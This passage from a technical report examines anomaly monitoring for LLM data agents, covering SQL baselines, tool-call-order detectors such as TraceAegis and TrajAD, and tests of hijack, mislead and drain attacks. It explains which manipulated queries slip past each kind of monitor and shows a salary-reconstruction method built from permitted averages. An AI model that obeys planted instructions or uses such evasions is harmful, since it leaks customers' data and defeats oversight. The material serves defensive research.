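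Agents that change data are even harder to monitor. Liu and colleagues observed that agents on Neon, a PostgreSQL hosting service, created 20 times as many branches (separate versions of a database for trying out changes) as people did and undid changes 50 times as often. SQL Firewall does not cover the `ROLLBACK` command, which undoes changes, so its log could contain an agent's trial updates without any record that the agent reversed them.

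The o3 results come from an old model and only 22 tasks, but newer logs from real customers also show heavy exploration. MotherDuck's *Agents Don't Query Like Humans Do* compares queries that people wrote in the database company's own interface with queries that agents sent through its MCP server. In the latest month, agents sent 29 times as many queries as people, up from 16 times and 6 times in the two months before. The median gap between queries was 4 seconds for agents and 60 seconds for people. The median agent query scanned 7,000 rows, compared with 200,000 for people, and many agent queries only read table schemas. MotherDuck sells its database for such workloads, and the comparison leaves out people who write queries in other tools.

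If these figures are typical, a detector that uses a baseline learned from people would wrongly flag nearly every agent for its speed. It might also miss an agent's bulk export, because people often scan that many rows.

### Repetition without identical text

Agents often repeat parts of their work. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini attempt each benchmark question 50 times, then broke the query plans into pieces such as scans, filters and joins. Distinct pieces often made up less than 10–20% of the total. Fifty identical plans, with no repeated pieces within a plan, would have given 2%, so 10% means about five versions of each piece.

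Whole statements repeat much less. The agent in *RelAgent* (2026), which writes SQL to prepare data for predictions, wrote 264 queries for 32 tasks, and no two were identical. Differences between the tasks explain some of the variety, but every query used a table with the same name and purpose. An agent may also write different SQL when asked the same question again. *AgentSM* (2026) reports that agents vary between runs even with the model's randomness set to zero. Exploration is more regular, since agents go through the same basic steps for different questions about one database.

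A study of query templates gives a rough idea of how many violations this variety would cause. In *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, Li, Mimno and Jo (2026) reduced 20,489 queries to 6,699 templates by removing literal values and the names of tables and columns. The 58 most common templates covered 30% of the queries, but covering 90% took 4,677. About 60% of the templates, or roughly 4,000, occurred only once.

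A standard way to estimate the chance that the next query will have a new template is to divide the number of templates seen only once by the total number of queries. Here that gives about 4,000 / 20,489, or 20%. At that rate, an agent that sent 12.67 such queries per task would cause two or three violations per task, and with blocking turned on it would finish few tasks without a blocked query.

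The true rate could be higher or lower. Most of the queries come from benchmarks, not agent logs, and they cover 376 databases, so one company's questions are probably more repetitive. But SQL Firewall's hashes include the names of tables and columns, so two queries are less likely to match.

Li and colleagues emphasise the common templates instead, and suggest that these could be safer, cheaper and easier to audit than SQL written by a language model. An agent that could only fill in fixed templates would suit SQL Firewall as well as the invoice program does, but it could not answer questions that nobody had foreseen.

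### One question, several queries

Suppose the shop's monitor has recorded one query for the question about late orders in Leeds:

```sql
SELECT customers.name, orders.total
FROM customers
JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
WHERE customers.city = 'Leeds' AND orders.status = 'late'
LIMIT 100;
```

`LIMIT` caps the number of rows. An employee asks the same question on four later days, and the agent writes it differently each time. On Monday it lowers the limit to 50. On Tuesday it starts from `orders` and joins `customers` to it. On Wednesday it uses `WITH`, which names an intermediate result and which appeared in 70% of the queries in *RelAgent*:

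```sql
WITH late AS (
  SELECT customer_id, total FROM orders WHERE status = 'late'
)
SELECT customers.name, late.total
FROM customers
JOIN late ON late.customer_id = customers.id
WHERE customers.city = 'Leeds'
LIMIT 100;
```

On Thursday it goes back to the recorded form but adds `orders.delivery_note`, in case the note explains the delay. As long as fewer than 50 orders are late, all four queries return the same customers and totals.

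Attackers also manipulate the agent three times. In the first, it sends the recorded query unchanged and then emails the result to an outsider. In the second, it requests data for York, although the employee may only see customers in Leeds. In the third, it removes the limit and changes the conditions to `customers.city <> '' AND orders.status <> ''`, which returns every order with a city and a status.

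The monitor could compare these seven queries with the recorded one by exact text, by template, or by the set of tables and columns that each query uses:

| Query | Exact text | Template | Tables and columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: lower limit | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| Harmless: tables in another order | Alert | Alert | No alert |
| Harmless: `WITH` | Alert | Alert | No alert |
| Harmless: extra column | Alert | Alert | Alert |
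| **False alarms** | **4 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **1 of 4** |
| Attack: same query, result emailed | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Attack: York | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| Attack: every order | Alert | Alert | No alert |
| **Missed attacks** | **1 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **3 of 3** |

Exact matching misses only the emailed result, but it flags every harmless query, so an alert indicates little more than that the query's text is new. Template matching, the closest of the three to SQL Firewall, ignores literal values, so it accepts a harmless new limit but also misses the York query. Matching by tables and columns raises only one false alarm, but it lets through the export of the entire order book.

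Tables and columns are probably the best starting point for monitoring an agent, provided that the monitor adds other signals. An estimate of the result's size, like DBSAFE's selectivity, would distinguish the full export from the harmless versions. The monitor can catch the York query only if it has the employee's permissions, and the email only if it has the trace. The provenance features of Pintor and colleagues might also help it recognise reworded queries, because the harmless versions all draw on the same customers and orders.

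### Version, task and user

SQL Firewall keeps one list per database account and does not distinguish between company users who connect through a shared account. To keep separate lists for two agents, or for two versions of an agent, an administrator has to give each its own account. Newer releases of the database can receive the identities of the end user and the agent through Oracle's Deep Data Security, and Oracle supports MCP servers that forward the signed-in user's token. Oracle built these features for access control, but a monitor could presumably use the same identities to choose a baseline.

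The agent's version matters because different models work through the same task differently. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) describes an agent that usually follows much the same steps as LangChain's, but the sequence varies with the model, which may repeat or skip tools. A change to the agent's model, instructions or tools should therefore count as a new version.

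A separate baseline for every combination of version, task and user would be the most precise, but each would have very little data. If the shop has two versions of its agent, ten kinds of task and 25 employees, it has 500 possible baselines, and a month with 1,000 tasks would provide an average of two tasks for each. The monitor could start with the most specific baseline and fall back on broader ones until it finds one with enough data, much as smoothing fills the gaps in a role's log with figures from the whole log.

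Schema reads could share one baseline per database, because agents explore in much the same way whatever the question. Queries that return customers' data, including small samples, need a narrower baseline. If the shop can maintain only one further division, dividing by requesting user is probably safer than dividing by task, because a hostile user can misdescribe the task. Dividing by task would do more, though, against an attack like the one in the Supabase demonstration.

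### How long to observe

Oracle's *Start Using SQL Firewall* advises administrators to keep recording until the number of new statements stays at zero, which may take several days to weeks. The sample chart in Oracle's *Description of the illustration sql_diagram.png* starts at about 225 new statements in mid-July and reaches zero by late August. It stays there for several weeks until about 60 new statements appear in late September. If an administrator had stopped recording at the start of September, all 60 would have been flagged as violations. Oracle gives no reason for the spike, but a quarterly report could cause one like it.

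For an agent that writes its own SQL, the number of new queries may never reach zero. It is more realistic to stop recording when the share of new queries has stopped falling. That share is also a forecast of the false-positive rate. If 5% of harmless queries were still new in the last week of recording, about 5% should raise an alert in the first week of enforcement.

The number and variety of tasks matter more than the number of queries. At 12.67 queries per task, 10,000 queries cover only about 790 tasks, and many of the queries will be routine exploration. A longer recording period includes more rare tasks but also gives an attacker more time to get queries into the baseline. Administrators can review the recorded statements before they generate the list. This is practical for an invoice program, but much less practical for an agent that has written thousands of different queries.

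### When the model, the instructions or the schema changes

After an update that changes an application's SQL, Oracle suggests that the firewall may have to "unlearn and learn, starting over". The administrator stops the recording, deletes or empties it, and begins again. A new model or a new prompt could require the same for an agent. The Berkeley hints altered how the agent worked without changing any tables or giving it new permissions. A developer who removed them from the prompt would see 22% more queries and 58% more partial attempts, even with no attack under way.

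The shop can do some of the relearning before it releases a new version. It can run a stored set of past questions through the agent on a test copy of the database and build the new baseline from the resulting queries. Oracle lets an administrator export an account's list from a test database and import it for the same account in production. Past questions won't cover everything employees ask next, so the monitor will still raise extra false alarms in the first weeks.

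Schema changes cause a different problem at each level of matching. If the shop renames `city` to `town`, every template that contains the column becomes new. In a baseline of tables and columns, an administrator can simply replace the old name. A schema change can also make a permitted query return more than before. Suppose the list includes this template:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = ?;
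```

If the shop adds a column for dates of birth, the query's text stays the same, so SQL Firewall would probably still permit it. The query would then return more personal data than it did when the administrator approved it.

For smaller changes, an administrator can add statements to the list from the violation log, and Oracle has added a procedure for approving a single statement. Each approval lets the account run the statement with any values, for any task. If an administrator approved the York query because it looked like the Leeds one, the agent could also query every other city.

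A surge of violations that begins with a release and affects all users is probably drift. An attack is more likely if the new queries are confined to one session or begin just after the agent has read a particular record. An attack on release day may go unnoticed among the false alarms. Until the new baseline is ready, the shop has to rely more on fixed rules, such as its ban on deleting rows.

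## Tool-call sequences as a baseline: TraceAegis and TrajAD

The order in which an agent uses its tools may vary less than its SQL, so it could be a steadier baseline than SQL Firewall's list of statements. It can also reveal manipulation when every query in the session is one the agent often sends. TraceAegis (October 2025) learns the usual order from an agent's past traces. TrajAD (February 2026) trains a language model to find the first step where a trace goes wrong.

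### One support task in two orders

Suppose a customer asks the shop where her late parcel is and which address it is going to. The support agent has five tools. `read_ticket` fetches her message, `match_sender` checks the sender's email address against the customer record, `get_order` reads the order's status, `get_address` reads the delivery address, and `reply` sends the answer.

Now suppose a stalker sends the same request in her name from another email address. He says the matter is urgent and that the agent should therefore answer first and check the sender afterwards.

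| Step | Normal session | Manipulated session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_ticket` | `read_ticket` |
| 2 | `match_sender` | `get_order` |
| 3 | `get_order` | `get_address` |
| 4 | `get_address` | `reply` |
| 5 | `reply` | `match_sender` |

In both sessions, the agent makes the same five calls about the same customer and could send identical SQL to the database. A monitor that judged each query separately would find no difference. The second session is abnormal only because the agent gave out the address before it checked who was asking.

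A monitor that checks only the order of calls could miss a genuine customer persuading the agent to fetch someone else's address, because the five calls could still come in the normal order. To catch this, the monitor would have to compare the contents of the calls and detect that `match_sender` confirmed one customer while `get_address` returned another customer's address.

### How TraceAegis learns what is normal

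*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) checks both the order and the contents of tool calls. It uses the tool names, inputs, results and order of calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can log, so it does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning. It also needs a set of past traces known to be normal.

TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels. Each tool starts at the earliest position it has in any trace, and an algorithm then lowers the levels until they are consistent across all traces. Tools that appear in either order end up on the same level. If some of the shop's normal sessions call `get_order` before `get_address` and others do the reverse, the levels are:

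1. `read_ticket`
2. `match_sender`
3. `get_order`, `get_address`
4. `reply`

It then splits each trace into execution units, which contain one tool from each level. The normal session above gives two:

- `read_ticket` → `match_sender` → `get_order` → `reply`
- `read_ticket` → `match_sender` → `get_address` → `reply`

Units recur more often than whole traces. One of the group's test agents refers patients to 18 hospital departments. A patient with two complaints may need any two, in either order, so there are 306 possible sequences but only 18 units.

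Finally, a language model derives behavioural constraints, which are the conditions under which a unit is normal. It reads each unit with its inputs and results, and writes a rule such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". If a patient with arm pain goes to the same department in another trace, the model merges the two rules into "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

Rules like this one list acceptable values, which works for symptoms because the same ones recur. It would work less well for the shop, because a list of customer ids whose addresses the agent has read is no help in judging a query about the next customer. The shop's rule would need to check that two ids in the same session are equal. A language model could write such a rule, but the group's published prompts only cover merging lists.

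### Order first, then meaning

TraceAegis first checks the order of a new trace. The manipulated session passes through levels 1, 3, 3, 4 and 2, and the system flags it because the drop from 4 to 2 breaks the hierarchy. The system also flags any trace that contains a previously unseen unit.

If the order is normal, a language model compares the conditions in the new trace with those in the rule. For example, a trace fails this check if the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even though it called the tools in a normal order. The comparison is deliberately lenient, so two lists of conditions match if any item in one is similar in meaning to an item in the other, regardless of what else the lists contain. This avoids false alarms over wording, but it might let an attacker add an illegitimate item next to a legitimate one.

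### Results and false alarms

TraceAegis was tested on two agents, one that sorts clinic patients by symptom and one that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each had 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained new sequences, which came either from requests outside the agent's job, such as searching the disk for sensitive files, or from instructions planted in a tool's result. The other half kept a familiar order but broke its logic, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

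Five language models judged the traces, first alone and then as part of TraceAegis. The paper does not report false-positive rates, so the ones below are calculated from its precision and recall, assuming that each test included 300 normal traces, which fits the accuracy figures. Each cell gives the model's result alone and then with TraceAegis.

| Model | Clinic: recall | Clinic: false positives | Purchasing: recall | Purchasing: false positives |
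|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% → 96% | 5% → 3% | 76% → 93% | 4% → 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78% → 97% | 2% → 8% | 49% → 93% | 2% → 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% → 97% | 12% → 9% | 75% → 93% | 3% → 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% → 94% | 16% → 16% | 39% → 86% | 5% → 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% → 93% | 52% → 36% | 35% → 71% | 1% → 22% |

TraceAegis improved recall in all ten comparisons but increased false alarms in five. Even its best clinic result would be hard to use in practice if attacks were rare. At the rates for DeepSeek-V3, 10,000 sessions that included 50 attacks would produce about 48 true alerts and 330 false ones.

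On the purchasing agent, the order check was the more reliable of the two. With every model, TraceAegis caught all 150 new sequences but only 64 to 130 of the 150 traces with broken logic. The levels also help limit false alarms. Without them, DeepSeek-V3 flagged almost half of the normal clinic traces, because the rules came from whole traces. One rule merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology.

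Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent that looks for security flaws in code. The company's testers attacked the agent, and TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 altered sequences. In one attack, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the tests the report depended on. These attacks provide better evidence about manipulation than the example of a misdirected patient, but the group gives no false-alarm figure for this agent.

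### How TrajAD makes abnormal traces

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a general detector on examples of traces that went wrong, rather than building a profile of one agent. Because labelled examples are scarce, they made their own and collected them in a benchmark called TrajBench.

TrajAD started with 37,625 successful traces of agents doing maths, reasoning, programming, web navigation and tasks in simulated environments. A language model removed those with faulty reasoning, which left 34,436. Software then picked a step in each trace, usually near the middle, and introduced a fault. A language model wrote the rest of the trace as if the faulty step had happened. Because the software had picked the step, it could label the fault without human work.

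The damage is of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers. The support agent could suffer any of them:

- Task failure: it looks up the wrong order number and gives the customer a wrong answer.
- Inefficiency: it answers correctly but reads the same order three times.
- Unwarranted continuation: it keeps searching after the customer has withdrawn her question.

The result was 31,742 abnormal traces, each paired with its original. Human reviewers of 500 samples agreed with the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its position in 94.5%.

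The group then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 90% of the traces. The model reads a trace, including the agent's reasoning, and outputs a verdict and the number of the first faulty step. In use, it would check the agent at fixed intervals. If it found a fault at step 4, the software would stop the agent, restore the state from before step 4 and let the agent try again.

### Finding the faulty step

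The TrajAD paper compares its detector with four general-purpose models that had no special training. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and abnormal traces. The last column counts a result as correct only if the model named the right step and described the fault in roughly the right terms.

| Model | Recall | Macro-F1 | Right step and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |
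| Gemma 3 4B | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |

Training clearly helped a small model. The group also concludes that general-purpose models can't locate errors whatever their size, but the largest one it tested has only 8 billion parameters. The comparison is weak evidence about the much larger models that a company might use for monitoring.

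TrajAD doesn't report a false-positive rate either. Its precision and recall suggest that it flagged about 17% of normal traces, although the exact figure depends on how the scores were averaged. A false alarm is less disruptive here than in a system that calls an analyst, since the agent only repeats a step.

TrajAD also performed fairly well on unfamiliar tasks. When the training data excluded the simulated environments, macro-F1 on those tasks was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% with them included. But the share of faults that it located and explained correctly fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

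Going back a step is a sensible response to an agent's own mistake, but less so to an attack. The shop can reverse a change to its database, but it can't recall an address the agent has already sent. A detector that checks only every few steps may find the fault too late. A stored injection also enters before the first faulty step. The stalker's instructions arrived at step 1, but his session goes wrong at step 2. Restoring the state before step 2 leaves the ticket in the model's input, so the agent may well obey it again. To recover from an attack, a monitor would have to find and remove the text that changed the agent's behaviour.

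### A legitimate sequence never seen before

Suppose the shop gives its agent a new tool, `check_courier`, which gets a parcel's location from the delivery company. TraceAegis would flag every session that used the tool until someone rebuilt the profile. TraceAegis would accept a new combination of familiar units, such as a session that needs an address but no order status. TrajAD has no list of permitted sequences, so a new tool would not by itself trigger an alert.

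| | TraceAegis | TrajAD |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | Normal traces from the same agent | Normal and abnormal traces from many tasks |
| Needed from each session | Tool calls and results | Tool calls, results and the agent's reasoning |
| New mix of familiar units | Passes the order check | Model judges whether it makes sense |
| New tool or new order | Alert | Model judges whether it makes sense |

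TrajAD's judgement is biased against exploration. Liu, Zhang and colleagues call a trace inefficient if a shorter one would have reached the same result. By that definition, most of the o3 sessions in the Berkeley experiment would be anomalous, because the model explored so much. A data agent often can't know which queries it could have skipped until it has run them.

Data agents are also a poor match for TraceAegis. Many do nearly all their work through one tool that runs SQL, so every trace looks like `run_sql` → `run_sql` → `run_sql`. A monitor could label each call with the tables it reads, but agents explore tables in no fixed order, and TraceAegis puts tools that appear in either order on the same level. After enough normal sessions, most tables would share a level and the order check would rule out very little. Both of TraceAegis's test agents followed fixed workflows. The Supabase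 sequence would have stood out only if the developer's agent normally followed a fixed workflow too.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) blocks actions that don't fit known legitimate executions, but it also records whether each value in a tool call came from the user's prompt, a trusted source or an untrusted one. A language model decides the cases that remain unclear by comparing the proposed action with the user's request, so an unfamiliar sequence can still go ahead if it serves that request.

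### Agent errors, attacks and synthetic data

Detecting an agent's mistakes is different from detecting an attack, because a manipulated agent may carry out an attacker's task perfectly, with no loop, invalid input or wasted step for an error detector to find. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, makes this distinction by classifying detectors according to whether they look for execution failures, safety risks or both. TrajAD looks for failures, and none of its three kinds of damage involves an attacker. TraceAegis looks for both, but its broken-logic traces are mostly mistakes that an agent might make unprompted, so its recall on them doesn't show how well it would recognise a theft.

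Even when synthetic traces imitate attacks, a detector trained on them may fail to detect attacks on real agents. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 traces written by a language model. They then tested the detectors on recorded runs from AgentDojo in which injected text had hijacked real agents. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless trace, so guessing scores 0.5. The five detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks.

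So the AgentDojo traces did contain usable signals, but the detectors had not learned to find them from AgentDrift. The researchers traced part of the problem to the way the model had written AgentDrift. For example, the text "2026" appears in 74% of its harmless training traces but only 5% of the attacked ones. They did not test TraceAegis or TrajAD, but TrajBench might have a similar flaw. In each of its abnormal traces, a language model wrote everything after the damaged step, while the normal traces are originals. A detector could score well, and more easily identify the right step, by detecting where the style changes.

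Other experiments suggest that order is a weak signal without the contents of the calls. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) gave detectors the sequence of tool names, the length of each result and a short code for each input. On tasks that were not in the training data, the detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.64. With the text of the inputs and results, the AUROC rose above 0.89. Abbasi and colleagues trained a sequence detector that did much better, reaching 0.94 on AgentDrift, but it depended on knowing the tools. When they hid all the tool names, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

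### How much evidence there is

Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Only four dealt with attacks on an agent's actions, such as misuse of its tools, compared with 56 on attacks through its input. Papers that mainly studied attacks outnumbered those on defence by 47 to 12. They found no approach that directly tackled execution-level anomaly detection. This slightly overstates the gap, since TraceAegis came out in October 2025, and they acknowledge that they may have missed recent work.

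By September 2026, Abbasi and colleagues had found eleven evaluations of detectors that work on agent traces, eight of them from that year. The tests still differ greatly from normal use. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no study varied that share to test performance when attacks are rare. Six evaluations did not test their detectors on data from a second benchmark or source. Only one, the evaluation of a monitor called Praetor, included attackers who changed their methods to avoid detection.

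## Evasion with permitted queries: tests on six data agents

Some attacks consist entirely of queries that the agent is allowed to run, so an attacker trying to avoid detection doesn't always need to disguise a forbidden query. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang and colleagues, June 2026) covers several such attacks, along with others that break rules outright. The tests didn't include an anomaly monitor, so the results show which attacks work on agents but not how many a monitor would detect.

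### How the tests worked

Wang and colleagues divide attacks by goal. A hijack makes the agent do something unauthorised, such as returning rows the user is not allowed to see. A mislead attack leaves the agent working as usual but makes it report a false figure. A drain attack wastes tokens or computing time without breaking any rule.

The group defined 14 techniques for these goals. A language model wrote 25 payloads for each technique by fitting five templates to five databases. A payload is the text an attacker plants in the data, or the requests they type. The group finalized all 350 payloads before the tests, whereas a real attacker could revise an attempt that failed.

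Four of the agents were open source: DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA. The other two were commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and the conversational agent in Google's BigQuery. BigQuery's agent runs only SQL, so it received 275 of the payloads. The group also ran the full set on DB-GPT with three other language models, which brought the total to 3,075 tests.

A hijack succeeded if it had any unauthorised effect, and a mislead attack succeeded if the agent's answer came within 10% of the attacker's false figure. A drain attack succeeded if it used more than five times the tokens or time of a harmless task on the same database. The success rates below are averages of the published rates for each technique.

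| Agent | Hijack | Mislead | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 24% | 4% | 5% |
| DB-GPT | 41% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepAnalyze | 23% | 71% | 41% |
| LAMBDA | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| Databricks | 1% | 57% | 55% |
| BigQuery | 14% | 60% | 9% |

DataInterpreter often failed to connect its task to the database, which left the attack with nothing to act on, so its low scores don't show that it is robust. In the mislead tests, it then answered 0, which counted as a failed attack because it was far from the attacker's figure. Successful hijacks could have severe consequences. In 9.3% of DataInterpreter's hijack tests, the largest share among the open-source agents, the effects reached the host computer, the network or files outside its workspace.

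The commercial services resisted hijacking much better than they resisted false information. When Databricks' agent refused, it often cited the policy it had to follow. But when a planted document contradicted a table, the agents used the attacker's version in 80% of tests on Databricks and 84% on BigQuery. The BigQuery figure may be too high for ordinary use, because the group supplied the documents as plain text and skipped the service's usual extraction step.

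Mislead attacks are hard to detect from SQL. Some payloads that worked on every model told the agent to cap large values before calculating a result, presenting this as a legitimate statistical choice. Analysts sometimes cap extreme values, so a query that caps them is weak evidence of an attack.

The drain results for the two commercial services are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report success rates for both but don't explain how they judged success. They say neither service exposes the traces, token counts and running times they needed to calculate resource use. An outsider could time the replies or notice an agent repeating itself, but those would be different tests. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that Databricks is easier to drain than DeepAnalyze.

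### What changed with the model

DB-GPT used DeepSeek-V3.2 in the main tests. The group kept everything else the same and replaced only the model:

| Model | Hijack | Mislead | Drain | All payloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 31% | 34% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 21% | 11% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23% | 16% | 8% | 17% |

Each of the three replacement models roughly halved the overall success rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the model redistributes the risk without removing it, which is true but understates this benefit. But not every technique became less effective. SQL planted in the data worked in 24% of tests with DeepSeek, 44% with Claude and 48% with GPT-5.2. With 25 payloads per technique, one payload changes a rate by four percentage points, so small differences mean little.

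### How two averages reveal a salary

Suppose an employee may ask the shop's agent for average salaries but not for any one person's salary. He learns that the ten warehouse staff earn 50,000 on average. He then asks for the average without their manager, which is 48,000. The manager's salary is the difference between the two totals:

10 × 50,000 − 9 × 48,000 = 500,000 − 432,000 = 68,000

Each query returns a single average, and both would be ordinary in a pay report. Neither would justify an alert from a monitor that checks queries one at a time.

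Wang and colleagues tested two versions of this attack. In the first, the attacker chose the queries, and in the second, the attacker gave the agent a broad objective and the agent planned them. On the open-source agents, the first version worked in 8% to 44% of tests and the second in 20% to 40%. Each worked in 12% of tests on BigQuery. Databricks blocked all but one of the 150 hijack payloads tested on it, and the exception was a reconstruction that the agent had planned.

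The underlying problem is much older than AI agents. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) pointed out that ordinary access controls keep no history of the information a user has received. Their example is a database of nine political donors that gives only totals for groups, such as donors from the steel industry or from the west. Together, the totals for 12 groups of three donors reveal exactly what each donor gave.

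A minimum group size does not solve the problem. *The Tracker*, by Denning, Denning and Schwartz, describes a database of 12 university staff that answers only questions about groups of two to ten people. Only one woman is a computer science professor, so a direct question about female computer science professors gets no answer. But the database does give the total salary of all five women, $90,000, and of the other four, $75,000, so she must earn $15,000. Denning and colleagues conclude that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still not protect individual records.

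### What a monitor must remember

To notice that two averages reveal a salary, a monitor has to remember which people each query covered. The answers themselves are unnecessary. Adam and Wortmann, in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, a survey from 1989, describe a method called audit expert that works this way for sums. It records each query as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every person included. The warehouse queries are equivalent to sums, because the user also knows the number of people, and they would look like this:

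```
All ten staff:        1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
Without the manager:  1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0
Difference:           0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
```

If adding or subtracting rows can produce a row with a single nonzero entry, the user can calculate the value for the person that entry represents. The software therefore refuses the query that would complete the calculation.

The time Audit expert needs to check a new query can grow with the square of the number of people in the database. That is manageable for ten warehouse staff, but the square of twelve million customers is 144 trillion. Audit expert also prevents only exact disclosure. A user might still learn that the manager earns between 65,000 and 70,000, which could be just as harmful. The log also doesn't record what a user knows from other sources, so a warehouse worker who knows his own salary can subtract that from a total too.

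This kind of memory requires more than the SQL text. Suppose the employee asks for the average warehouse salary on Friday and again on Monday, and a new worker joins in between. The queries are identical, but their answers together reveal the new worker's salary. Adam and Wortmann warn that users can exploit such differences between versions of a database. The monitor would have to save the list of people whose data went into each answer. FlowGuard calculates similar provenance but does not store it.

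A simpler rule limits how many people two queries may have in common. If every query must cover at least *K* people and any two may share at most *r*, the minimum number of queries needed to reveal a value is:

1 + (*K* − 1) / *r*

With groups of at least 100 people and an overlap of at most ten, this gives 10.9, so an attacker needs at least 11 queries. Adam and Wortmann consider such minimums too low to be a practical obstacle. They are even less of an obstacle for an agent, since OpenAI's o3 averaged 12.67 queries per task in the Berkeley experiment. The rule also prevents useful work, such as a hospital publishing one figure for all its patients and another for those who received a particular treatment.

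### Splitting the queries

A monitor that clears its memory after each session will miss the salary calculation if the employee asks his second question the next day. Keeping a longer history for each user solves this but requires more storage and slows the checks. It does not help if two employees ask one question each and compare answers, because each user's history then contains one harmless average. According to Adam and Wortmann, Dobkin and colleagues recognised that limits on overlapping queries do not stop several users who cooperate.

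The monitor could instead combine everyone's queries. It would then catch the two employees, but it would also raise an alert when a finance analyst and a warehouse planner independently asked the same two questions. If the agent uses one shared login, the database's log already combines the queries, and the monitor can't determine whether one person received both answers.

The database can also make its answers slightly inaccurate, for example by randomly changing each average by up to 500. The warehouse average is still accurate to within 1%. But the first total can be off by as much as 5,000 and the second by 4,500, so the employee can only tell that the manager's salary is between 58,500 and 77,500.

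An attacker could repeat a query many times to average out the random changes. Differential privacy formally controls this by adding random noise to each answer and counting the answer against a limited privacy budget. NIST describes it as a technique that quantifies the privacy risk to people in a dataset. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* discusses it as a provable defence against reconstruction attacks, which approximately determine a sensitive feature of everyone in a dataset, and tracing attacks, which determine whether a particular person is in it.

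Snowflake's *Getting started with differential privacy* describes assigning these budgets to groups or users. Snowflake rejects any query that would exceed the budget until the budget refreshes. Snowflake's *Adjust privacy controls* explains that one setting determines both how much noise each aggregate (such as a count or average) receives and how many aggregates the budget allows. If the budget is 10 and each aggregate may use 0.1, an agent could request 100 aggregates. That would cover only seven complete tasks if the agent sent 12.67 queries per task with one aggregate in each.

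Snowflake links privacy budgets to users by factors such as their role or account, and it separately counts the privacy loss of each account that queries the data. Two people with separate budgets can therefore learn more together than either could alone, although the noise still prevents an exact calculation like the one for the manager.

Denning proposed another method, which calculates each answer from a random sample of the group, so a user can't control exactly whose salaries the average includes. The sampling error is smaller for larger groups, so this works better for a survey of thousands of people than for a warehouse with ten.

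### Cost as a sign of attack

Drain attacks also consist of permitted queries, but they leave a more obvious trace. Wang and colleagues measure it with the resource amplification ratio:

ratio = cost of the attack / cost of a harmless task

The overall ratio of an attack to a harmless task is the larger of two ratios, one for tokens and one for running time. If a harmless task takes 15,000 tokens and 20 seconds, and an attack takes 30,000 tokens and 200 seconds, the ratios are 2 and 10, so the overall ratio is 10.

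A monitor needs to measure both time and tokens. Requesting one long-running query wasted the most time, while getting the agent to pursue many unproductive lines of enquiry wasted the most tokens. Another technique exploited differences between programming languages. If 37 of 1,000 products are defective, SQL can return a defect rate of 0 because it drops the fraction when dividing whole numbers, while Python returns 0.037. An agent that must make the two answers match may keep repeating the calculation.

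In the worst cases on LAMBDA, a single query ran past the 30-minute limit. One paired every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table the same size, about 190 trillion pairs in all. The query plan would have shown this in advance, but selectivity would not have if the query returned only a count. LAMBDA could not cancel the query, so the agent stopped responding.

Wang and colleagues also counted how many drain payloads reached different ratios, which indicates how many a monitor would flag if it alerted at each ratio. The table leaves out DataInterpreter because it so often failed to reach the database.

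| Alert at a ratio of | DB-GPT | DeepAnalyze | LAMBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 72% | 78% |
| 5 | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| 10 | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 3% | 8% | 15% |

A low threshold would catch most attempts, but the study contains no figures for how many harmless tasks would also exceed it. A high threshold would miss many attempts, although each of those would do less damage than the ones it caught. An attacker could still send a hundred requests that each use twice the normal resources.

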